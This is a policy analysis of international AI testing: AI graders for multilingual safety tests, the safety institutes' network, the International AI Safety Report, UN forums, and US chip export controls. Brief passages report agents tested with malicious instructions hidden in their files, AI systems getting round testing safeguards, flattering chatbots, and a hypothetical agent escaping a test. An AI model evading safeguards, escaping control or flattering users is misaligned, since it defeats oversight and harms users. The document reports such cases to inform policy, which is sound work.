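Marking thousands of answers in ten languages is slow, so testers would like another AI model to do it. In the language exercise, the institutes checked whether this works by having both an AI grader and people who knew each language mark the same answers.

In one prompt, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model replied that the hair must include the root and have been stored properly, and recommended consulting a professional. The AI grader accepted the answer because it was factual and carried a warning, but the human marker rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the user. This was the most common kind of disagreement, in which a model began with a warning but then helped anyway, and the AI grader gave it credit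 for the warning.

The grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin, but on no more than 5% of the English. The models' overall scores in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of their English scores, so the grader's errors in Japanese were large enough to hide a real difference between the languages or create a false one. Vij and colleagues avoided this problem by using the human marks for their published scores. But most languages had only a few markers, and some of them changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

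AI graders were less reliable when they graded agents. Seah and colleagues used two graders. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Kiswahili was among the three languages with the most disagreement, although the grader in the earlier exercise had agreed with Kenya's markers at least 95% of the time. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but a ministry should not assume that a grader that works for chatbots will work for agents.

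Translation can also spoil a test. One prompt was meant to get the model to violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's markers pointed out that this copyright had expired in their country in 2016, so the model could not violate it there.

The Farsi results were more worrying. One agent leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English, but Canadian staff who read the records found that this was because it was less capable in Farsi, not more careful. It was worse at following instructions, including the malicious ones that testers had hidden in its files, and it often failed to work the tools. The staff expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, which is the opposite of what someone would expect from the pass rates alone.

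### What outsiders can't see

**Access to models.** The network's exercises mostly used models that anybody can download, so the institutes did not need a company's permission. The American and British institutes did need Anthropic's agreement in 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. According to NIST, they had access for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release. They also published a technical report.

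This is still largely true in the United States. In May 2026, the American institute announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, President Trump signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't mention testing and gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies. The institute's parent agency, NIST, has only a consultative role. The American officials who see a new model first may therefore not be the ones who belong to the network.

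Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would withhold test questions about hacking or about biological and chemical weapons, as well as details of successful jailbreaks, because criminals could use them. Developers might also train their models on published questions, which would ruin the test. These are good reasons, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the most important tests the way the three institutes checked GSM8K. Institutes that trust each other can still compare findings in private, and this may be the network's most useful function.

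The case for hiding which model did badly is weaker. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but don't say which results belong to which. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by as much as 31 percentage points in some categories, so a Kenyan official choosing between them would want to know which did better. Singapore put the test questions online, so somebody with enough computing power could probably work out which model was which.

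The member institutes have unequal resources. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues put the UK institute's funding at about £100 million until 2030, and reported that the American institute had $10 million for a year and around a dozen staff. The members' legal powers also differ, because the EU's AI Office is a regulator too.

The members also have very different roles in the tests. Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in the three exercises and found that the leaders also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's staff marked Kiswahili answers in the language exercise. They had a much larger role in the agent exercise, for which they wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks. The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, although the hacking strand used the US institute's version of one set of puzzles.

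Adan and colleagues argue that contributing to a test doesn't give an institute the ability to run one alone. They want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of the work. They rely on published documents, so they can't tell whether Kenya wanted a larger role. There is no record of Canada, a much richer country, running models in these exercises either, so a lack of money doesn't fully explain Kenya's limited role.

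They also point out that the AI graders for agents were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers have little control over the tools. The warning is fair, but it fits the earlier exercise less well, because the grader there did worst in Japanese.

### Should the network write the International AI Safety Report?

The network is an obvious candidate to take over the International AI Safety Report, as Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024. The institutes have technical staff and public money, and one of them already houses the report's secretariat. The institutes could also measure a risk that nobody has measured, which the report's current writers can't do.

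The case against this is stronger, at least for now. Twenty-nine countries nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, but the network has only ten members, and China is not one of them. A report from the network would look like the view of one group of mostly rich countries. The network's staff also work for governments, which can change an institute's priorities, as the British and American governments did in 2025, so they would find it hard to be as independent as the present writers.

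The institutes would also have to judge their own work, because the report assesses how reliable AI tests are. Araujo and colleagues reported that some critics already worry that the institutes are too close to the companies they test. An institute that needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. The report also covers subjects such as job losses, on which the institutes' tests provide little evidence.

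A more modest arrangement would keep most of the benefit. The report's writers could give the network a list of questions they couldn't answer. The institutes could then choose a few to test together and publish the results in time for the next edition.

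## What have governments done with the findings?

Governments often cite the reports and have probably borrowed some of their categories, but it is much harder to find a decision that a government would have made differently without them. Summits have mostly ended in general declarations. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, backed the first full International AI Safety Report but not the second, and voted against appointing the members of the UN panel.

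### Citing, copying and acting

A citation is weak evidence that a report influenced a government, because an official can cite it to support something she had already decided. Shared wording is somewhat better evidence, though the report and the government document may both have taken it from an older text. The most convincing evidence would be a decision that changed because of a finding, such as a government funding a testing laboratory. Showing this would require an earlier draft of the decision or an account from an official who took part. There seems to be no well-documented case yet.

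The EU's code of practice is a natural place to look for the Safety Report's influence, because Bengio and Privitera helped to chair its drafting and the report covers all four risks on the code's compulsory list.

The drafters could also have found this list elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, points out that major AI companies were already considering these risks in their own tests, though inconsistently. Another possible source is the AI Act, which the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, two months before the interim Safety Report came out. Its preamble mentioned problems of control.

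The Safety Report may still have influenced how the drafters described each risk or what they asked companies to measure. To show that it did, a drafter would have to identify a clause that changed because of the report, since similar wording and a shared chair are not enough evidence.

The EU has also changed the Act for reasons that had little to do with science. In 2026, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months. According to Bruun and colleagues, the European Commission had said that national authorities and technical standards weren't ready, while some commentators blamed lobbying by the United States and companies.

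The route from evidence to law is easier to follow in California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill on frontier AI and asked a group of academics for advice. They published their report in June 2025, and about three months later he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, also helped write the first two editions of the Safety Report.

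In August 2026, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published material from a discussion among AI policy specialists. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, the specialists said the law's incident-reporting rules drew on both California's expert report and the Safety Report. The speakers were anonymous, so outsiders can't ask them which provision came from which report.

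Evidence may not explain why Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second. The second was milder, and he might have signed it without any expert report. Bengio's team was not free to recommend policies, so a government that receives the Safety Report needs somebody else to turn its findings into proposals. California had appointed its own experts to do that, and if the report did influence the law, it probably did so through them.

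The most specific claim about borrowed wording came from participants in the same discussion, who said that the Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law and are driving work to track risks. Tanner and colleagues do not name the law. Legislators could have come up with any one of these categories independently, but the presence of all three suggests borrowing.

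Borrowed categories don't show that officials in Beijing share the report's level of concern. Some of the participants thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only when they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Others thought recent American actions and new models had already begun to change their minds.

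### Paris and New Delhi

France held the third summit in the Bletchley series on 10 and 11 February 2025, less than two weeks after the first full Safety Report came out. It renamed the event the AI Action Summit and organised it around fair access to AI, inclusion and the public interest. Governments had commissioned the report for these summits, but the organisers did not invite Bengio to present it in the official programme, and he discussed it at side events instead. According to Bruun and colleagues, the programme also gave companies no clear opportunity to follow up on the safety commitments they had made in Seoul the year before.

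The January 2025 edition covers energy use and bias as well as loss of control, and the French organisers gave more attention to the first two. This disappointed specialists in risks such as loss of control. Critics of the earlier emphasis on advanced AI welcomed the change because it made room for the energy use of large models, bias, and poor performance outside the English-speaking world.

Sixty-two states, the African Union and the EU eventually signed the Paris statement. China signed, but the United States and the UK did not. The British government cited concerns about national security and "global governance", although some commentators thought it disliked the new theme or wanted to stay close to the United States. The UK had run the Safety Report, which the summit was supposed to receive, but still refused to sign the summit's statement. A government's support for the evidence is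 therefore a poor guide to which declarations it will accept.

A year later in New Delhi, the United States did sign the summit declaration, joining China and 84 other countries in calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, as AFP reported in The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. The declaration listed voluntary initiatives but included no concrete commitments to regulate AI. Critics thought it too generic to protect the public.

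The declaration is poor evidence that the Safety Report influenced governments, because a government could call for trustworthy AI without having read any report. The Indian hosts did know about the report, since one of their ministers had written a foreword to the second edition. The declaration's lack of commitments probably made it easier for the United States to sign.

### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

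The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, academics and civil society groups. Secretary-General António Guterres later said 111 of the participating countries had never been part of any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

In his opening speech, published by the United Nations, Guterres said the UN's scientific panel would provide the evidence and the Dialogue must "give the world direction". He named safety as the first of four priorities and wanted countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility.

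Bengio and Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chairs, then presented its preliminary report. It covered the rapid progress of AI agents, the concentration of computing power, and links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users. It also treated the AI divide as more than a lack of access. A country may be able to buy chatbots for its schools and still have no influence over how companies develop them, because it lacks the infrastructure, the trained people or a capable public service.

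The UN consulted governments and others for six months before the meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, which means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions they need for AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. The consultation came before the panel published its report on 1 July, so the ranking can't show how governments reacted to the findings.

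The ranking doesn't necessarily mean that governments care less about safety either. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A minister in a country with no such team can do little with a finding about AI and cyberattacks, and might reasonably want to set one up first.

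But the two aims can also compete for funding. A government choosing between a data centre and a testing laboratory may well prefer the data centre for the jobs it is expected to bring. Capacity-building is easier to agree on because it requires nothing, except perhaps money, from the countries where the leading developers are based.

The best testimony that the reports have influenced governments comes from the Brookings discussion on 23 July. Participants thought different international forums were converging on similar risks, including job disruption, biological threats, loss of personal autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. They gave the Safety Report and the UN panel's report part of the credit. Several also thought the panel had given the UN an account of the problem that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract.

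This is the opinion of a small group of specialists, who are more likely than most officials to have read both reports. Recent events also encouraged agreement, since OpenAI had confirmed its role in the Hugging Face breach only two days before the group met. Agreeing on a list of risks is also a modest achievement, because a government can accept that AI helps criminals hack and still oppose every proposed rule on hacking tools.

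Some requests in Geneva were more practical. In the safety session, Costa Rica asked for shared terms and comparable ways of classifying risks before the next Dialogue, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Safe, secure and trustworthy AI*). The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, and the current mandate provides for none after that. The panel's members serve until February 2029, so unless governments extend the Dialogue, the panel could spend more than half of its term without the forum created to discuss its work.

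### The September call for control of frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a much more demanding text. They wanted companies to accept compulsory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would also explore a new institution to set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI systems crossed defined capability levels.

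Twenty-two leaders backed the call at its launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had backed it. The call is not binding and leaves the capability levels for later negotiation.

The leaders gave their reason at the start of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), citing recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. They also cited warnings from scientists and technology executives. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach the same day, so the published brief can't have prompted the call, although the people who wrote it may have spoken to officials beforehand.

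The timing suggests the incidents influenced these governments more than the reports did. Still, the February 2026 Safety Report had described conditions in which such an event might happen. Officials who had read it may have understood the breach more quickly or been readier to believe it mattered. That would be a contribution, but public documents would contain almost no evidence of it.

### Bridgetown and the request for a framework

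The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), Guterres asked for comparable assessments and common terminology so that national approaches could work together. He also wanted countries to share lessons from serious incidents and get better at testing AI in local conditions.

His largest request was for a multilateral AI risk management framework. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and The Brussels Times both report that he wanted it within a year. According to allAfrica, it would include:

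- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- safeguards, standards and basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can apply these measures

"It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said before the summit, describing the framework as something countries could use to build their own arrangements for AI safety. Its lack of legal force makes it easier to accept, but would also make the third item on the list difficult to achieve. A developer can refuse to show an evaluator its new model unless a law, a contract or the risk of losing customers gives it a reason to agree.

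Guterres supported part of his case with the panel's second thematic brief, on capacity-building, published the day before. The brief stressed the value of countries testing AI in their own languages, because models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. It may help him raise money for his capacity-building plans, but it didn't prompt them. In July, he had announced that he would soon propose a global fund for AI, and more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN capacity-building network, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

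The network had grown to 27 centres by November. The fund is less advanced. Guterres hopes for initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the hosts' closing declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The declaration is a political appeal rather than an agreement between governments, and the organisers had not planned to negotiate such an agreement. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could use.

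As of early December 2026, no government appears to have announced negotiations on the framework. The UN had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend the summit, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline with about eleven months left to meet it. The New York Dialogue in May would be an obvious place to begin.

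### Why the United States stepped back

The United States nominated an adviser for the January 2025 edition of the Safety Report. Its officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked why. The US government may have objected to the contents, or it may have been withdrawing from international bodies more widely, since it left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026.

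The United States was more open about its reasons at the UN. On 12 February 2026, it requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), an account by the UN's information centre in Brussels (UNRIC). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not record a vote.

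The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition this century. The previous September, the United States had told the Security Council that central control of AI would hold back innovation and help authoritarian governments misuse the technology.

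This is a weak criticism of the panel, which has no power to regulate. The Americans have a better case when they also object to where the process might lead. In July, Guterres said the panel would provide evidence and the Dialogue would provide direction. By November, he was asking for independent oversight of advanced models. US officials could fairly say they had predicted this kind of development.

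The usual advice to a country worried about bad rules is to stay and argue for better ones. The UK's representative did something like this at the February meeting. He said the panel's legitimacy depended on its independence and rigour, and urged members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreements and then publish the procedure. Ukraine objected specifically to the panel member nominated by Russia and abstained, though it supported the panel's creation.

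The United States has only partly withdrawn. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke in Geneva about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Two of the panel's members are American, although they serve as individuals. The US government also cooperates with other countries on its own terms. In June 2026, it and 34 other nations signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

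| Text or decision | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, January 2025 | Nominated an adviser | Nominated an adviser | Bengio |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Bruun and colleagues |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | Declined to back it | Backed it | Bengio and colleagues |
| Members of the UN panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Did not vote against | UNRIC |
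| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | The Daily Tribune |
| Norway–Finland call, September 2026 | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories | Hindustan Times |

China has the better record of taking part, but the two governments responded to the last two texts in the same way. Both signed the declaration that required almost nothing of them, and neither was among the first to sign the call for compulsory testing. Britain and France were not among the first signatories either, though France later issued its own call, which 17 states and 10 AI developers had endorsed by 20 November.

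### China's two approaches

China has a nominee who advises on the Safety Report and two members on the UN panel. At the February meeting, China's representative urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Most governments expressed the same priority in the consultation for Geneva, so China is closer to the majority on this subject than the United States is.

China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation and a partner for countries that want to develop their own AI capabilities. That role differs from assessing evidence, so the organisation does not directly compete with the Safety Report or the UN panel. It could, however, compete with the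 UN for governments' attention and for the authority to define good cooperation on AI.

The specialists at the Brookings discussion thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. They noted that it had few high-level signatories, few African members and no Western ones. Some suggested that China had done more for other countries' capabilities by releasing AI models that anybody can download.

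They may be right, but the number of signatories is not a good reason to dismiss the Chinese organisation. Only 28 countries and the EU backed the Bletchley declaration, which also contained few firm commitments, and the Safety Report still grew out of that meeting. A better test will be whether the organisation's members receive computing power, training or anything else that they couldn't have obtained without it.

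### What a forum loses without the United States

The scientific loss is limited because American researchers still contribute to the Safety Report, sit on the UN panel, and can publish without their government's permission. American companies can also comment on drafts, as several did in 2025.

The loss of confidential information is probably more serious. Under President Trump's June order on early access to new models, the federal government will use a classified process to decide which models count as the most advanced. American officials could therefore learn about a dangerous capability weeks before anyone else. The UN panel has no right to that information, and the United States has less reason to share it now that it has stepped back from the panel.

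A forum without the United States also has little direct power over the companies that matter most. The US government prefers to rely largely on companies to regulate themselves. In September, Trump brought leading technology executives together to sign an agreement mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times.

Other governments can still impose conditions on companies that want to sell in their countries. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the EU's code by January 2026. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Macron of France similarly proposed that developers would have to accept the principles of his call before entering a market.

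This works for the EU because few companies want to lose hundreds of millions of customers, but Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that a government should buy an AI model only if it can cut the model off in an emergency. She also thought a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. A large AI company could probably refuse these terms without losing much revenue. Small countries therefore benefit most from a common set of conditions, and are hurt most when the country where the developers are based, which could impose those conditions directly, does not take part.

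Participants in the Brookings discussion agreed that American involvement would improve any international forum's chances of success. But the New Delhi declaration had American support and contained no concrete commitments, while the Norway–Finland call was more demanding and lacked American support. Governments may be able to agree on stronger wording without the United States, but very few of the developers they want to test are based in the countries that signed the call.

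## Why can shared evidence not settle export controls?

Governments disagree about export controls on AI chips partly because they disagree about facts, but mostly because they want different things. Scientists can study how much computing power a dangerous AI system needs, but they can't establish whether the United States ought to stay ahead of China. Much of the evidence on how well the controls work is also secret.

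### What the United States restricts

Export controls are national rules that restrict the sale of goods abroad. The United States introduced controls on AI chips in 2022 to keep China from getting processors for advanced AI and military uses, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design, may not sell its two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, to China.

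The United States has loosened its rules for an older chip, the H200. In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must check every shipment before export, under the rule published in the Federal Register (2026). The US government also charges a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible, said sales on these terms would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is as much an economic aim as a security one.

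The United States still allowed H200 sales to China in late November, but Nvidia had stopped making the chips. Financial Express reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it no longer shipped them, but didn't explain why. The Chinese government also restricts H200 imports because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips. Both governments therefore limit the same trade, for different reasons.

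On 16 November, the Commerce Department extended the controls to rented computing power. Chinese companies had been legally using Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre that will give such customers more computing power than about 750 H200s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the department thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. The rental limit exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

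The timing had little to do with any scientific report. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thought a controversy involving Nvidia had driven the new rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced AI chips*.

### Five questions in one dispute

People who argue about export controls are often arguing about different questions. Research can answer some of these much better than others.

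| Question | How far can research answer it? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| How far do dangerous capabilities depend on compute? | Quite far | Techniques change quickly, and some dangerous systems are small |
| How much do the controls slow China, and how much leaks through? | Partly | Companies, smugglers and intelligence agencies hold the best data |
| Is one country's lead good for the world? | A little | People disagree about whom to trust with power |
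| Who should bear the cost? | It can show who does, but not who should | Countries and companies have conflicting interests |
| Could the two sides verify a bargain? | Quite far | Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets |

### How far danger depends on compute

The scientific reports help most with this question. The United Nations panel lists computing power, data and engineering talent as the main inputs to AI. This supports the basic assumption behind export controls that a country with fewer chips will find it harder to build frontier AI.

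The panel's figures also show that the relationship is loose. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. Yet American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year and Chinese institutions produced 35, a ratio of less than two to one. These numbers suggest that skilled developers can do a lot with a small share of computing power, but they don't show that compute hardly matters, because "notable" doesn't mean "most capable".

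The shares describe where the clusters are, not who uses them. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, those chips count towards the rest of the world's 10%. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such rentals supply 24% of China's AI computing power. On that estimate, Chinese users would have closer to 20% of the total than 15%. The calculation is rough because it combines two sources with different dates and methods, but officials who quote the 15% should know that it excludes chips rented abroad.

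Linking capability to danger is harder. A criminal can download an openly released model and run it on a few chips, and some specialised biology tools need far less compute than a leading chatbot. Researchers haven't agreed on where the danger begins, as their proposed limits on training compute differ by a factor of 10,000.

The new American limit on rentals shows how much depends on the number chosen. A company that rented 750 H200s and ran them at 40% of their maximum speed would need roughly a year to perform 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The limit therefore allows serious AI work but not a quick attempt to train a frontier model. Whether the limit is right depends on which dangers the United States is trying to prevent. If it is mainly worried about biological tools, the limit may be too high to help much.

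### How much the controls slow China

China's AI developers have relied heavily on gaps in the export controls. Rentals supply 24% of the country's AI computing power and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22%, according to Institute for Progress estimates in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Critics can cite these figures as proof that China can get around the controls, and supporters can cite them too, because closing the gaps could cut China's supply by nearly half.

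Early signs in November suggested that closing one gap mattered. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to lease data centre capacity in Indonesia, and that the new rule might delay the next model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, into 2027. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* quotes Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, as saying the rule "sets everyone back in China". Chris Miller, an American historian and the author of *Chip War*, called it "a pretty big shift" if the United States enforces it at least half-heartedly. Lau and Miller know the industry well, but a developer whose model is late has a reason to blame US policy.

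In the long term, export controls could have the opposite effect, because Chinese companies that can't buy or rent American chips have to buy from Huawei, which can then spend the money on developing better chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, thinks China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). To find out whether the controls help Huawei, a researcher would need to know how good its chips would have become without them, and nobody can observe that.

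Even simpler facts are hard to establish. Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for the H200, yet about 600,000 of the chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Perhaps Chinese companies want the chips but their government doesn't. The Commerce Department approved sales to New Matrix, a Chinese company, but The New York Times found an empty building at its listed address, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. Two analysts suspected the company was a front. An intelligence agency may know more about such buyers, but it is unlikely to tell an international scientific panel.

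Despite the secrecy, a study reported by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in openly released Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Other researchers can download the same models and check the finding, so a scientific panel could assess this sort of evidence. But the patterns don't show how many chips a developer used, or whether it smuggled them into China or rented them abroad before the November rule.

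### Whether one country's lead is good for the world

Bessent considers an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use for cyberattacks. Supporters of this view can add that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and test its systems without falling behind, while two equally advanced countries may both skimp on safety.

Chinese president Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He also warned that unequal access to AI could create new injustices, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). On this view, a secure American lead would itself be a danger, because other countries would depend on decisions made in Washington and California.

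Part of this disagreement is factual. Political scientists could study whether countries with a lead in a dangerous technology have used it cautiously, though there are few examples. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and historians still argue about what it did with that advantage. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. If he is right, a narrow lead may create race pressure without the safety margin that supporters hope for.

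The rest of the disagreement is about values, and it could persist even if officials accepted the United Nations panel's evidence in full. The panel warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". An American official could cite this as a reason to keep the Chinese Communist Party from leading in AI, and a Chinese official as a reason to end American dominance. A Kenyan official might reasonably conclude that neither country should have so much power.

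### Who pays for the controls

The controls impose costs on people who had no say in them. Data centre owners in Southeast Asia bought Nvidia chips to serve Chinese customers, and they now have 90 days to get an American licence or stop serving them. If they lose those customers, American companies may take over the chips, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The January rule on the H200 also favours American buyers, since it forbids exports that would reduce their supply.

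An economist could usefully estimate how much each group gains and loses from export controls. But even with an accurate estimate of Malaysia's losses, a Malaysian minister would want to know why her country should bear those losses for the sake of American security, and she might ask for compensation.

The United Nations panel comes fairly close to taking a position on export controls. Its members write that better worldwide access to compute would make lagging countries less dependent, weaken "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support", and open new markets for suppliers. They also expect national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models. The passage is about countries that lag far behind, so it offers little guidance on how many chips the United States should sell to its main rival. The panel's rule against recommendations would also prevent it from giving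 a number.

### Whether the two sides could check a bargain

In principle, the United States could sell China more chips in exchange for China letting inspectors confirm that nobody used them for weapons or for training the largest models. Neither government appears to have proposed this publicly. Inspectors would have to count the chips, locate them and check what they were computing. How to do this is a technical problem, and one of the safer ones for scientists from rival countries to work on together.

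Verification under the American licences is still limited. The laboratory tests a chip before it leaves the United States, but after that the system depends heavily on the buyer to keep unauthorised users out. That is a weak safeguard if the buyer's address can be an empty building. Better verification would help the two governments check whether each had kept its promises, but they would still have to decide what to promise.

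### Can controls and joint safety work go on together?

The simplest reason to think export controls and safety talks can coexist is that they already do. In 2024, two years after the first chip controls, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to fire nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Xi met Trump on the day the rental rule took effect and called for better communication on AI safety risks. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades while negotiating arms control treaties with it.

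Both countries would also suffer if an AI system got out of control, whichever was ahead in AI. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggested before the talks that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might "help create a better atmosphere", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. McGuire expects little from a dialogue with China, but he thinks it could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. An American and a Chinese specialist thus both favor talking about safety without waiting for an agreement on chips.

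The first argument against the controls is that they worsen China's view of American motives. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, called the November rule a new source of friction and said the United States should take concrete steps to repair the damage, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's commerce ministry went further, accusing the United States of departing from what the two presidents had agreed and threatening countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both comments come from a state-run newspaper, so they are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese scientists think.

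The United States has also traded export controls for concessions. In late 2025, it suspended for one year a rule that had extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. In exchange, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and magnets, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* (2025). A Chinese official could fairly ask why the United States would trade restrictions for metals if those restrictions protect the world from danger. American officials could answer that rare earths matter to their security too.

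A stronger objection is that the controls punish openness. Suppose a Chinese developer's AI agent escapes from a test and the developer wants to warn American researchers. A useful warning would describe the system and the hardware it ran on. If the hardware included smuggled Blackwell chips, the developer would be confessing to a breach of American law. The study of numerical patterns in Chinese models shows that this risk is real, because its evidence came from weights that the developers had published. A developer could avoid another such study by no longer releasing its models.

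There is some evidence that sanctions have kept scientists away, mainly that the NeurIPS conference refused papers from certain Chinese scholars in 2026. But it did so because of a sanctions list, not the chip controls, and there seems to be no equally clear case involving visas at the bodies described here. Staff of Huawei, which is on a US trade blacklist, still contributed to the Singapore research priorities that year.

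On this evidence, export controls and safety work can coexist as long as the work doesn't require anyone to reveal much. Scientists can still review published research, agree on definitions and sign joint statements. The trust argument is much stronger for incident reports and joint tests, where one side has to show the other its failures. A promise not to use safety disclosures as evidence of export violations might help, though American prosecutors would probably object.

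### One dialogue with two names

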